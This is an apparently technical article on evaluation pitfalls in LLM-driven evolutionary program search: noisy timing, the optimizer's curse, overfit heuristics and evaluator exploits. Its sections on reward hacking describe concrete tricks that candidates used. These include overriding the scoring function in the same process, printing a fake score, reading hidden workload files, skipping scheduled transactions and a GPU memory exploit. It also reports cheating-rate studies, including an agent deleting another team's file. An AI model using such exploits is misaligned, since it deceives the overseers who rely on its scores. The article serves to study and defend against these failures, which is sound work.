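*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the winning program tends to look better than it is, even when each program's measurement is right on average, because the search picks the program with the highest measurement. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. With a million equally fast candidates, the winner would look about 9.7% faster than it is.

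Real candidates differ in speed, which reduces the problem. Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their simulation results that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for normally distributed speeds and errors. The real share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true speeds and e is that of the measurement error. The table applies the formula to 1,000 candidates whose true speeds have a standard deviation of 1%. Averaging n independent timings divides e by √n.

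| Timings per candidate | Error after averaging | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 1% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

When each candidate is timed only once, four-fifths of the winner's measured lead is luck. The search also ends up with a slower program, because a candidate with a lucky timing has displaced a faster one.

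### Re-timing the finalists

Timing all 1,000 candidates 100 times takes 100,000 runs. Timing each candidate once and then timing the best 20 another 100 times takes only 3,000. The second set of timings has to replace the first, because the 20 were selected partly for lucky first timings. A fast candidate with an unlucky first timing can still be eliminated. *KernelBrain* (2026), a search system for GPU kernels, narrows its candidates in three stages with 4, 16 and 60 timing runs. Between 10% and 19% of its initial candidates reach the last stage.

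An evolutionary search selects candidates in every round, so a lucky score can also mislead later rounds. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a search over the code that surrounds a language model. Three accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search chose them, but only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 on fresh runs. An inflated score can make the next version look worse when it is just as good, so the project measured every accepted version again before judging the next one.

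Retesting can change which search run looks best. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) evolved ways of combining small language models to write code. Scores fell by 5–7% when they were averaged over five evaluation runs instead of taken from one, and the best design after retesting didn't come from the search run with the highest original score.

Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points; with 256, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points. Asking the same 16 questions again wouldn't fix this, because the loop had selected instructions that suited those questions. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate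 was still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not beat the simple rule of keeping any that scored better over whole runs.

Repeating each evaluation becomes impractical when evaluations are slow. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) needed about four hours to benchmark one candidate data system under different loads. At that rate, benchmarking 100 candidates five times each would take about 83 days on one machine.

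### Timing errors that don't average out

Averaging removes only errors that vary from run to run. If something in the setup favours one program every time, a thousand repetitions will make the score very precise but won't correct the bias.

The classic demonstration is *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009). The researchers tested whether a compiler's highest optimisation level, O3, produced faster programs than the level below it. They varied the link order, the order in which the compiler's tools join the pieces of a program into one file, which doesn't affect what the program computes. Across 33 link orders for one benchmark, O3 appeared to cause anything from a slowdown of about 7% to a speedup of about 8%, and each result was repeatable.

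Link order matters because it changes where code sits in memory, which affects how well the code fits into the processor's caches and buffers. Changing the total length of the environment variables, text settings that the operating system passes to every program, altered one small program's running time by about 33% in many cases and by almost 300% in one. None of the 133 recent papers that Mytkowicz and colleagues surveyed dealt adequately with this kind of bias.

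A search is particularly vulnerable to measurement bias because every rewrite can shift the rest of the program in memory. An edit that doesn't improve the algorithm may then produce a speedup that appears in every repeated measurement but disappears when the program is linked differently. Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend measuring each program in many randomly chosen setups, which turns the bias into noise that averaging can reduce.

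GPU timings also vary because the clock speed changes with load and temperature. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) reports a rise from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz within one session. If every run of program A is timed before program B during such a rise, B gets the faster clock. Alternating between the two programs fixes this.

Fixing the clock also makes timings more consistent, but the results may not apply to normal use. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that Nvidia's profiling tool held one GPU at 53% of its top clock speed, which made kernels take about 1.8 times as long. The ranking of kernels could also change, because memory doesn't slow down with the processor clock. A kernel that spends its time waiting for data therefore slows down less than one that spends it calculating.

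Mistakes in timing code can hide real gains as well as create false ones. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), a custom timing loop paused between trials, which let the GPU's clock speed drop, so the researchers wrongly retracted a real speedup. The order of measurements can affect timings even when the clock speed is steady. In *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026), memory read times drifted by 43% over a series of tests as the GPU's caches and address tables warmed up. Because the tests ran in order of matrix size, the drift looked like an effect of size until the researchers randomised the order.

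Other jobs on the same GPU cause some of the largest errors. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KREX* that running eight benchmarking commands at once on a GPU raised measured times to between 1.5 and 3.2 times their normal values. In one search, the fastest kernel took 49.0 microseconds and the next fastest took 50.3 when each ran alone on the GPU. With 64 agents sharing the GPU, they measured 53.9 and 49.3, so the search would have kept the slower one. Sharing reversed six of the ten pairwise rankings among that search's candidates.

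Reserving a GPU for each search avoids this but wastes most of its capacity. In one session that Feng and colleagues profiled, the GPU was active only 3.4% of the time. Their system lets commands share the GPU while they compile and check code, and pauses the other commands whenever one runs a timing loop. On Nvidia GPUs, it completed 3.4 times as many commands as a system that reserved the GPU for each whole command.

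Very short kernels remain hard to time even on a reserved GPU. In tests on one Nvidia GPU, one in 20 repeat timings of kernels that ran for less than a tenth of a millisecond was at least 12% slower than the original timing. An evaluator therefore needs many runs to detect a 3% gain on such a kernel.

Current practice deals with many of these errors. *Xe-Forge* (2026) runs each GPU kernel 200 times to warm up and then times 100 runs, clearing the cache before each. Coding agents using the checklist in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) check whether a gain is larger than the noise measured now on this GPU, rather than in an earlier run. Some candidates tamper with the timer, and these precautions aren't designed to handle that.

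### Scores without timing noise

An evaluator can avoid timing noise by calculating a program's score instead of timing the program. All three common ways of doing this can give scores that don't match the program's real speed.

*Instruction counts* record how many instructions a program executes, but not how long each one takes. Adding up a large table row by row takes about as many instructions as adding it up column by column. But if the computer stores the table by rows, the column-by-column version keeps jumping to distant memory addresses and can be several times slower.

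*Static cost models* estimate the running time from the code without executing it, for example by adding up a typical time for each instruction. The superoptimiser STOKE used such a sum to guide its search. Modern processors can execute several independent instructions at once, so four additions may take one cycle if they are independent and four cycles if each depends on the previous result. A plain sum gives both versions the same estimate. Some newer models are trained on past timings to predict speed, which makes them surrogates.

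*Simulated cycles* come from a program that imitates a processor step by step. A detailed simulator can account for memory delays and parallel instructions, but it takes much longer to run and is only as accurate as its model of the chip. It also doesn't remove bias from memory layout. When Mytkowicz and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on a simulator, one program ran from 20% slower to 10% faster with O3, depending on the link order. Because they had the simulator's source code, they could trace the difference to whether one frequently used loop fitted into a single cache line.

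Anthropic's kernel-builder task, originally a take-home test for engineers, scores a correct program by the number of simulated cycles it takes, and fewer is better. The program has to move many inputs down a tree, combining each input with the value at the current node to choose the next branch. It runs on a simulated processor that can carry out several operations in one instruction and apply an operation to several numbers at once.

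In October 2026, Farahbakhsh and colleagues reported that AgentDiscover had reached 960 cycles, about 154 times as fast as the simple starting program. The best of the four other search systems they tested reached 1,098 cycles with the same language model. AgentDiscover's best result fell from 976 cycles to 973 and then to 960 as it spent more on the model. On this evaluator, one run of each program is enough to show that the 973-cycle program is faster than the 976-cycle one. An evaluator that used a clock with 2% noise would have to time each program about 340 times for that 0.3% difference to be twice its standard error.

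The cycle count is an exact score for the task, but it doesn't predict the program's speed on any real chip. The comparison between search systems is less certain, because each system was run only once and a language model writes different programs each time. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search systems 40 times each on several tasks. On the problem of copying data between clouds, EvoX had the worst average result, but its best result from 40 runs beat the best results of the other two.

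### How well does a fast kernel transfer to another chip?

Even a carefully measured running time may apply only to the machine it was measured on. Fast matrix multiplication, for example, splits the matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on how much fast memory a GPU has and how it groups its threads. *GPU Goldmines* (Sharma, Levine and colleagues, 2026) tested every valid combination of such settings for one kernel on GPUs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. On average, the best settings for one GPU reached 77% of the best possible speed on another. In the worst case, settings chosen for an Apple M2 reached only 40% on an Nvidia RTX 5080.

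Changing the software had a similar effect. The kernels ran inside web browsers, and settings tuned for one browser configuration kept only 70% of the best speed in another on the same GPU. Settings for multiplying a matrix by a single vector transferred better, keeping 95% of the best speed across GPUs. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to memory bandwidth, which limits the speed of that operation so strongly that the settings hardly matter.

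The speed of kernels written by language models also varies between machines. *KernelBenchX* (2026) compared each correct kernel's speedup over the standard PyTorch version on several GPUs. A kernel's largest speedup was typically 2.15 times its smallest, and 21.4 times in the most extreme case. On Nvidia's A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on its L20. A search that timed candidates on an A100 could therefore keep many kernels that are slower than PyTorch on an L20.

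Some gains depend on instructions that only certain chips have. In *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote 18 kernels for running two language models on Amazon's Graviton4 processor. All used the chip's instructions for multiplying matrices of 8-bit integers, which many older processors lack. The kernels were on average about 1.5 times as fast as the existing ones. In the complete program, they made reading a prompt 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast, but generating text only 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast.

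This is not a problem if the program will only run on the machine that scored it. A program meant for many machines needs an evaluator that covers several of them and a rule for combining the scores. Sharma and colleagues compared two rules for choosing one group of settings for all four GPUs. Maximising the average kept 90% of the best speed overall and 60% in the worst case, while maximising the worst result kept 88% and 70%.

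### Random seeds in model training

Noise is a particular problem when the candidate is a recipe for training an AI model. A number called the seed usually determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data, so the same recipe can produce better or worse models with different seeds. A lucky seed may produce a model that really is better, and a team that only wants one good model can keep it. But that model is little evidence that the recipe is better, because the next run will use a different seed.

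Suppose a new recipe improves the average result by as much as one standard deviation across seeds. With three seeds per recipe, the standard error of the difference is 0.82 standard deviations, nearly as large as the gain. Eight seeds per recipe would make the gain twice the standard error. A gain half as large would need 32 seeds per recipe, so the evaluator would have to train 64 models to compare two recipes.

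*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, with random search for finding intrinsic rewards, which are extra training signals for reinforcement-learning agents. With three seeds per training task, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random-search candidate scored 0.610. The researchers then retrained each method's three finalists with ten fresh seeds per task. The best CMA-ES finalist scored 0.596, and the best random-search finalist scored 0.632.

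All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower with the new seeds, as the optimizer's curse would predict, but all three random-search finalists scored higher, which the curse would not predict. The paper suggests that the change of seeds may explain both results. One random-search finalist rose by 0.108, more than the 0.097 gap between the two methods during the search. Even the winners' new scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used these scores to choose the best finalist from each method.

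## How does search exploit a flawed evaluator?

Measuring a program again usually exposes a lucky score, but not a false score that recurs because the evaluator fails to check something that matters. An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well through such a flaw without doing the intended task. AI researchers often call this reward hacking. The language model can produce an exploit by accident. For example, a bug that makes a program skip half its work can look like a large speedup, and the search will keep it.

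A search is good at finding rare flaws because it tries many candidates. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 hits a particular flaw. A person who tests 100 programs has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a search that tests 10,000 has a 63% chance.

Selection then spreads the exploit. When FunSearch chooses parents at its starting temperature of 0.1, a group of programs that scores one point higher than another is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to supply a parent. If a false packing scored 3.6 and the best real one 2.6, nearly all later candidates on that island would descend from the false one. FunSearch's periodic resets could then copy it to other islands.

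### Scheduling three transactions out of 300

One benchmark task is to find a good order in which to process database transactions, some of which have to wait for each other. There are three workloads of 100 transactions each. The score is 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), where makespan is the total time the schedule takes. Oved and colleagues included this task in a comparison of three search systems, giving each system 40 runs of 200 candidates. The table shows each system's best program.

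| System | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

The evaluator checked that each schedule was a valid reordering of the transactions it contained, but did not check that it contained all 100. AdaEvolve's program passed by scheduling one transaction per workload and skipping the other 99, which gave a score of 1,000,000/47.

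A score nearly five times that of the best complete schedule would make most researchers suspicious. The flaw in OpenEvolve's program is harder to spot because the program scored only 13% above EvoX's, which could be mistaken for an ordinary improvement. It completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction trick. A researcher who ran the system three times would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to do more runs, since the extra runs test the benchmark as well as the search.

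A follow-up paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), found that in the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit, and over a third of all candidates received its score. It also compared the search systems with independent sampling, where the model writes every program from the task description alone. With the same number of tokens, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of sampling. The ratio fell to 1.02 when the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04. Almost all of AdaEvolve's apparent advantage on this task therefore came from the evaluator's failure to check that every transaction was scheduled.

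The researchers also examined the best program from each run on the other tasks.

| Task | What the evaluator wrongly accepted | Best programs that did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | schedules with transactions missing | 3 of 120 |
| Copying data between clouds | plans that send no data | 2 of 113 |
| Copying data between clouds | plans that misreport their own price | 2 of 113 |
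| Serving language models | servers that answer 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | nothing | 0 of 120 |
| Spreading points out in a triangle | nothing | 0 of 120 |

The two mathematical evaluators check the finished object directly, so a candidate can't leave part of the job undone. The systems evaluators simulate a process, and their designers had to think of each way a program might fail to carry it out.

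### Unchecked outputs, shared processes and leaked data

Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran into similar problems while preparing the benchmarks for AgentDiscover. They describe three kinds of flaw: incomplete checks of the output, scoring that the candidate can control, and test data that leaks. The table compares the scores of some exploits with the best legitimate scores on the same tasks.

| Flaw | What the candidate did | Exploit's score | Best honest score |
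|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | returned two samples in place of a whole cleaned-up signal | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |
| Incomplete check | replaced a table with copies of one long row | 0.994 | 0.737 |
| Control of scoring | replaced the function that measures correlation | 200,000,000 | 0.7948 |
| Control of scoring | printed a score of a billion and exited | 1,000,000,000 | 0.7948 |
| Leaked data | read the hidden workloads from a file | 0.44 (balance only) | 0.25 (balance only) |
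| Leaked data | used answers worked out from inputs that earlier candidates had printed | 0.201 | 0.153 |

The two-sample trick worked because the signal-processing evaluator scores the output on smoothness and correlation with the true signal but doesn't check its length. A two-point signal can't change direction, so it is perfectly smooth. Any two pairs of different numbers also have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line always fits two points.

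The table task is to reorder rows so that a language model can reuse its work when a row begins like the one before it. If every row is the same, each row after the first completely matches the one before it. The evaluator never checked that the output still contained the original data, so a program could score well by returning identical rows.

Correcting the signal-processing evaluator cut AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL, the next best system, from 0.103 to 0.016. The corrected evaluator still measures the real goal poorly. It gives the exact clean signal a score of only 0.727 because it penalises the signal's natural oscillations, and the best output from each of the five search systems scored higher. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the scoring formula so that their results would remain comparable with earlier work.

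A candidate program can control its own score if it runs in the same process as the evaluator, because Python code can replace functions that other code in the process will call later. Using separate processes doesn't prevent this if the evaluator loads the candidate's results with `pickle`, a Python format whose files can run code chosen by whoever made them. The corrected evaluators run the candidate and compute the score in separate processes, and they accept only the expected types of data from the candidate.

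The leaks came from a task about spreading an AI model's work across graphics processors. The evaluator scores each plan on the next recorded workload, so a candidate program has to predict that workload. AgentDiscover's sandbox kept the workload file away from the agent, but the candidate programs could read it when they ran. Searching the code for forbidden keywords didn't help, because a program can assemble a file path from pieces that contain none of them.

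The agent also saw whatever its candidates printed, and the evaluator replayed the same workloads in the same order each time. Early candidates could therefore print their inputs, which the agent could use in later candidates. Farahbakhsh and colleagues now withhold printed output and error messages from the agent. This stops the leak but makes ordinary crashes harder to diagnose.

A score can lead to the same behaviour even when the evaluator has no bugs. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's customers, warns about scores that subtract a penalty for each broken constraint. If skipping a delivery saves 15 points and incurs a penalty of 10, the search will learn to skip deliveries. Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty. Rejecting every candidate that breaks a constraint would be stricter, but candidates that come close would get no credit. A search can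 use penalties along the way and still require the final result to satisfy every constraint.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company claimed that the system produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard PyTorch versions (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025).

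Outside users tested the kernels within days. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. By February 24, Sakana had acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The exploit had let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

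Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used benchmark for writing GPU kernels, describes a possible memory exploit. The evaluator first runs the reference program, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. If the candidate kernel's output is then assigned to the same memory, a kernel that does nothing appears to return the right answer very quickly. Overwriting that memory before the candidate runs would prevent this.

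The update lists other tricks that no test of the output can catch, because the output is correct. Some candidates call an existing library instead of implementing a kernel. Others contain a kernel but never call it, and run a simpler version instead. Whether these count as exploits depends on the purpose. A benchmark of kernel-writing skill has to reject them, but a customer who only wants fast code may be happy with a library call.

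Since then, kernel evaluators have added several kinds of check:

- *Code rules.* *Kevin* (2025) trained a model on 180 KernelBench tasks and found that it sometimes copied the reference program. The researchers added strict rules to catch this and similar behaviour.
- *Repeat runs.* The company Wafer requires two runs on the same input to match bit for bit. This caught a kernel that read past the end of its allotted memory and returned whatever happened to be there. It can't catch a kernel that gives the same wrong answer twice, and it will reject a valid kernel whose threads add numbers in a varying order.
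- *Plausibility checks.* The KernelBench update includes guidance on whether a claimed speed makes sense. Memory speed sets one such limit. If a kernel has to read a gigabyte and the GPU can read two terabytes per second, no correct version can finish in under half a millisecond.
- *Held-out tasks.* *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* keeps a set of real tasks away from the agents, to find out whether a better score on the cheap tests they can use means better code.

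Even so, a kernel that passes an evaluator may still be wrong, as the audit in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* showed.

### How often do current models cheat?

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

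Gray Swan's definition covers exploiting an evaluator, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The rates therefore show which models are more likely to take forbidden shortcuts, but they don't predict how many candidates in a search will be exploits.

A low cheating rate gives limited protection when a search makes many attempts. If each run has a 0.8% chance of cheating, 100 independent runs have a 55% chance of containing at least one cheat, and selection may favour it. A well-behaved model can also exploit the evaluator by accident, for example by writing a scheduler that loses transactions through a bug.

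Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't reliably prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit prohibitions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. Some cheating also shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test equipment.

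### Which defences work?

Isolating the evaluator is the only reliable way to stop candidates from rewriting their own scores. It has to be isolated from both the candidate program and the agent that wrote it, as the leaked workloads showed. Google Cloud recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see, and rejecting candidates that use certain Python features, such as `eval` and `os`. Its list omits `open`, the ordinary function for reading files, so the list alone wouldn't have stopped the workload leak. Isolation also doesn't fix an incomplete check, so a perfectly isolated evaluator would still have given the two-sample signal a score of 0.9259.

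The remedy for incomplete checks is to compare the output with trusted data, such as the original list of transactions. This remedy has the clearest measured effect, the fall from 5.06 to 1.02. But each comparison covers only the failures someone anticipated. In the cloud-copying task, Oved and colleagues had already added a test that all the data arrived. Some plans passed this test but were still priced at a fraction of their true cost, because the simulator took its prices from data the candidate supplied. Only a comparison with the original price list exposed these plans.

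Running the winner again doesn't catch such a plan, since it returns the same false price. In the transaction audit, the new check detected the invalid results, and the second run only supplied the output to check. The audit took about six re-runs per search instead of 200, because Oved and colleagues went through each search in order and re-ran a candidate only if it would beat the best valid score so far. They suggest recording during the search how much of the task each candidate completed, which would make re-running unnecessary.

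Hidden tests catch candidates that have memorised the visible ones. Google Cloud advises customers to test winning candidates on held-out data after the search, but doesn't say how many exploits this catches. Hidden tests also need their own checks, because they will miss any flaw they share with the visible tests. For example, AdaEvolve's scheduler could skip 99 transactions in any workload, so fresh workloads wouldn't expose it unless the hidden test also counted the transactions.

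A second AI agent can look for flaws that nobody has listed. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) introduced Vesper, in which an inspector agent reads each scored candidate's code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged candidates can't become parents. In tests on packing 26 circles, with two runs per setting, the inspector flagged 16.6% of GPT-5.2-Codex's candidates when the agents could search the archive and 7.8% when they couldn't. It flagged none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

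Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. They tested only two models on one task, which is weak evidence, and Gray Swan's lowest cheating rate came from a much newer and stronger model. The inspector was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the weaker of the two models, so it was judging the stronger one's code. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many exploits it missed or how many legitimate candidates it flagged. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the cheating rates from its own language-model monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

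Without the inspector, GPT-5.2-Codex's top scores exceeded 10¹⁰, although no packing can score above 2.88. The circles' areas can't add up to more than 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. Under that limit, the sum of the 26 radii is largest when they are all equal, which gives √(26/π), or about 2.877. After the search, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3.

The best remaining packing scored 2.63599, whether or not the agents could search the archive. With the inspector, the best packing scored 2.63110 with archive search and 2.63599 without it. A one-line limit did as well as the inspector on this problem. The search also found an excellent packing despite absurd exploits in its archive, so an exploit doesn't always ruin a search. But a limit like this requires a known ceiling, which many open problems lack, and it misses any exploit that scores below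 the ceiling.

Catching an exploit may not stop other agents from cheating if they can still see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested teams of agents that shared a record of their submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had also been empty. A search whose agents can read every earlier candidate may therefore need to remove exploits from the archive as well as from the list of parents, and start new agents that have never seen them.

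## Do discovered heuristics work on new instances?

Even if a search never exploits a flaw in its evaluator, it can produce a program that does well only on the instances used to score it. As Wei argued, this does no harm when the goal is a single answer. But a heuristic for loading lorries has to work on future loads, and its score during the search is only a prediction of how well it will do on them.

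### How far off can a score be?

Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate's score is its average over m randomly drawn instances. Its true score is its average over all the instances that could have been drawn. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With N candidates, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most N times that. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for ε gives

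ε = √( ln(2N/0.05) / (2m) ).

So with 95% probability, none of the N scores is off by more than ε. For 8,000 candidates, ε is 0.036 with 5,000 instances and 0.36 with 50. With three instances, ε is 1.45, which is useless because a score between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1. The number of candidates matters much less than the number of instances. With 5,000 instances, testing 8 million candidates instead of 8,000 raises ε only from 0.036 to 0.044.

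The formula assumes that someone fixed all N candidates before drawing the instances. An evolutionary search breaks this assumption because it writes each candidate in response to earlier scores on the same instances. For example, a test might have 50 yes-or-no questions with answers decided by coin flips. The first program guesses all 50 answers. Each of the next 50 programs changes a different one of those guesses, and the score goes up or down by 0.02, which reveals the right answer to that question. The 52nd program combines these answers and scores 1.0, but on new questions it would be right only half the time.

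For 52 fixed candidates and 50 instances, the formula gives a limit of 0.28 on the error in a score, but the last program's score is off by 0.5. A valid limit has to count all 2⁵⁰ lists of answers that the search could have reached, which raises it to 0.62. It applies only to new instances drawn in the same way as the original 50.

### FunSearch's packing rules

In online bin packing, a program has to put each item in a bin before seeing the next, using as few bins as possible. The two usual heuristics are first fit, which picks the oldest bin with enough room, and best fit, which picks the fullest one that still has room. Romera-Paredes and colleagues started FunSearch from best fit and had it evolve the rule for ranking the bins.

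*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) describes the instances used to find two of the resulting heuristics. One search used 20 instances of 120 items, with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100 and bins that hold 150. These instances resemble OR1, the smallest of four standard test sets. The other search used five instances of 5,000 items, with bins that hold 100 and sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which here looks much like a bell curve. The table shows how many more bins each heuristic used than a lower bound on the minimum number needed.

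| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

Both rules did even better on instances with more items than those used in the search. With 100,000 Weibull items, FunSearch's rule saved about 1,500 bins out of roughly 41,500.

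The Weibull rule worked on new instances, even though the formula above gives no guarantee with only five instances. The formula must hold even when instances differ greatly from each other. Here each instance contains 5,000 items from the same distribution, so a rule's score hardly changes from one instance to the next.

Herrmann and Pallez found that FunSearch's OR1 rule reduces to two thresholds. If the item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin, the rule picks one of the tightest fits. Otherwise it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be a new one. Suppose one bin has 60 units free, a later one has 95, and an item of size 45 arrives. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, which nothing can fill because every item is at least 20. FunSearch's rule chooses the second bin, which leaves 50 units there and keeps the first bin available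 for an item between 53 and 60.

### Packing items of other sizes

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five heuristics from language-model searches and five classic ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Three of the evolved ones came from FunSearch and two from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics. Best fit ranked first, using 5.85% more bins than the lower bound on average, and FunSearch's OR1 rule ranked second. FunSearch's Weibull rule used 113.21% more bins than the lower bound and came last on every dataset, including one that also had Weibull item sizes but with different parameters.

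The original results still held for the original distribution. When Sim and colleagues generated new 5,000-item instances from it, the Weibull rule used 0.69% more bins than the lower bound, and best fit used 4.14% more.

Part of the problem is that the rules contain fixed numbers. Multiplying every item size and the bin capacity by 1,000 leaves the packing problem unchanged, but it can change the Weibull rule's choices because that rule adds terms with different powers of the sizes. In the OR1 rule, thresholds of 7 and 21 are tiny compared with a bin of 150,000, so the rule behaves almost like first fit. First fit is a reasonable heuristic, which may be why this rule held up better.

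Sim and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of item order from that of item size. They kept sizes between 20 and 100 and evolved item orders that made one heuristic beat all the others. They checked how often each heuristic came within 1% of the winner on instances it hadn't won. FunSearch's two rules for this range of sizes did so on 20% and 28% of instances, compared with 12% for best fit. On the 12 independent datasets, the figures were 30% and 27% for the two rules and 40% for best fit. The rules kept their advantage over best fit on unfamiliar orders but lost it when the sizes changed.

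Retuning the constants didn't help. Across the 12 datasets, it changed the results by between −2.5% and +0.9%. On OR4, the tuned OR1 rule used 5.16% more bins than the lower bound, up from 2.47% before tuning and worse than best fit. Sim and colleagues had tuned the rule on five instances, which is very few for ten thresholds.

Herrmann and Pallez had more success by using the idea behind FunSearch's code to write a new rule with just two adjustable thresholds, which they fitted separately to each distribution. On the sizes from 20 to 100, their rule beat best fit by 2.71% and FunSearch's rule by 0.71%. On the Weibull sizes, a version of it beat them by 3.39% and 0.12%, respectively. All their experiments, including the fitting, ran in a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch had sampled its language model about a million times.

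They also dispute that FunSearch made a discovery on an established open problem. They found no earlier work on packing items from these two distributions, so best fit was a weak baseline. They concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs.

In FunSearch's defence, Romera-Paredes and colleagues had predicted that "automatically tailored algorithms" would become common practice, and a tailored rule doesn't need to work everywhere. A warehouse whose mix of items stays the same could use one to save bins for years. If the mix changes, the warehouse needs a new search or a return to best fit, but the rule's original score wouldn't show this.

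### Problem size

Performance depends on the number of items as well as their sizes. Herrmann and Pallez found that the OR1 rule does worse on average than best fit with fewer than 90 items. The rule holds bins open for a close fit, and if the items run out first, those bins stay partly empty. The Weibull rule has a larger disadvantage on short sequences. Searches that score only long sequences can't detect this weakness, but an evaluator that averages over many instance sizes, as in AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, could.

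Running time can also become a problem on larger instances. In one of the searches by Cheng and colleagues, the best program for scheduling a batch of transactions begins by comparing both possible orders of every pair. That is 124,750 pairs for the 500 transactions in each test workload, and would be about 1.25 billion for 50,000 transactions. Similarly, a routing heuristic that examines every group of three stops would do about a million times as much work for 10,000 stops as for 100.

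### New openings against the same opponent

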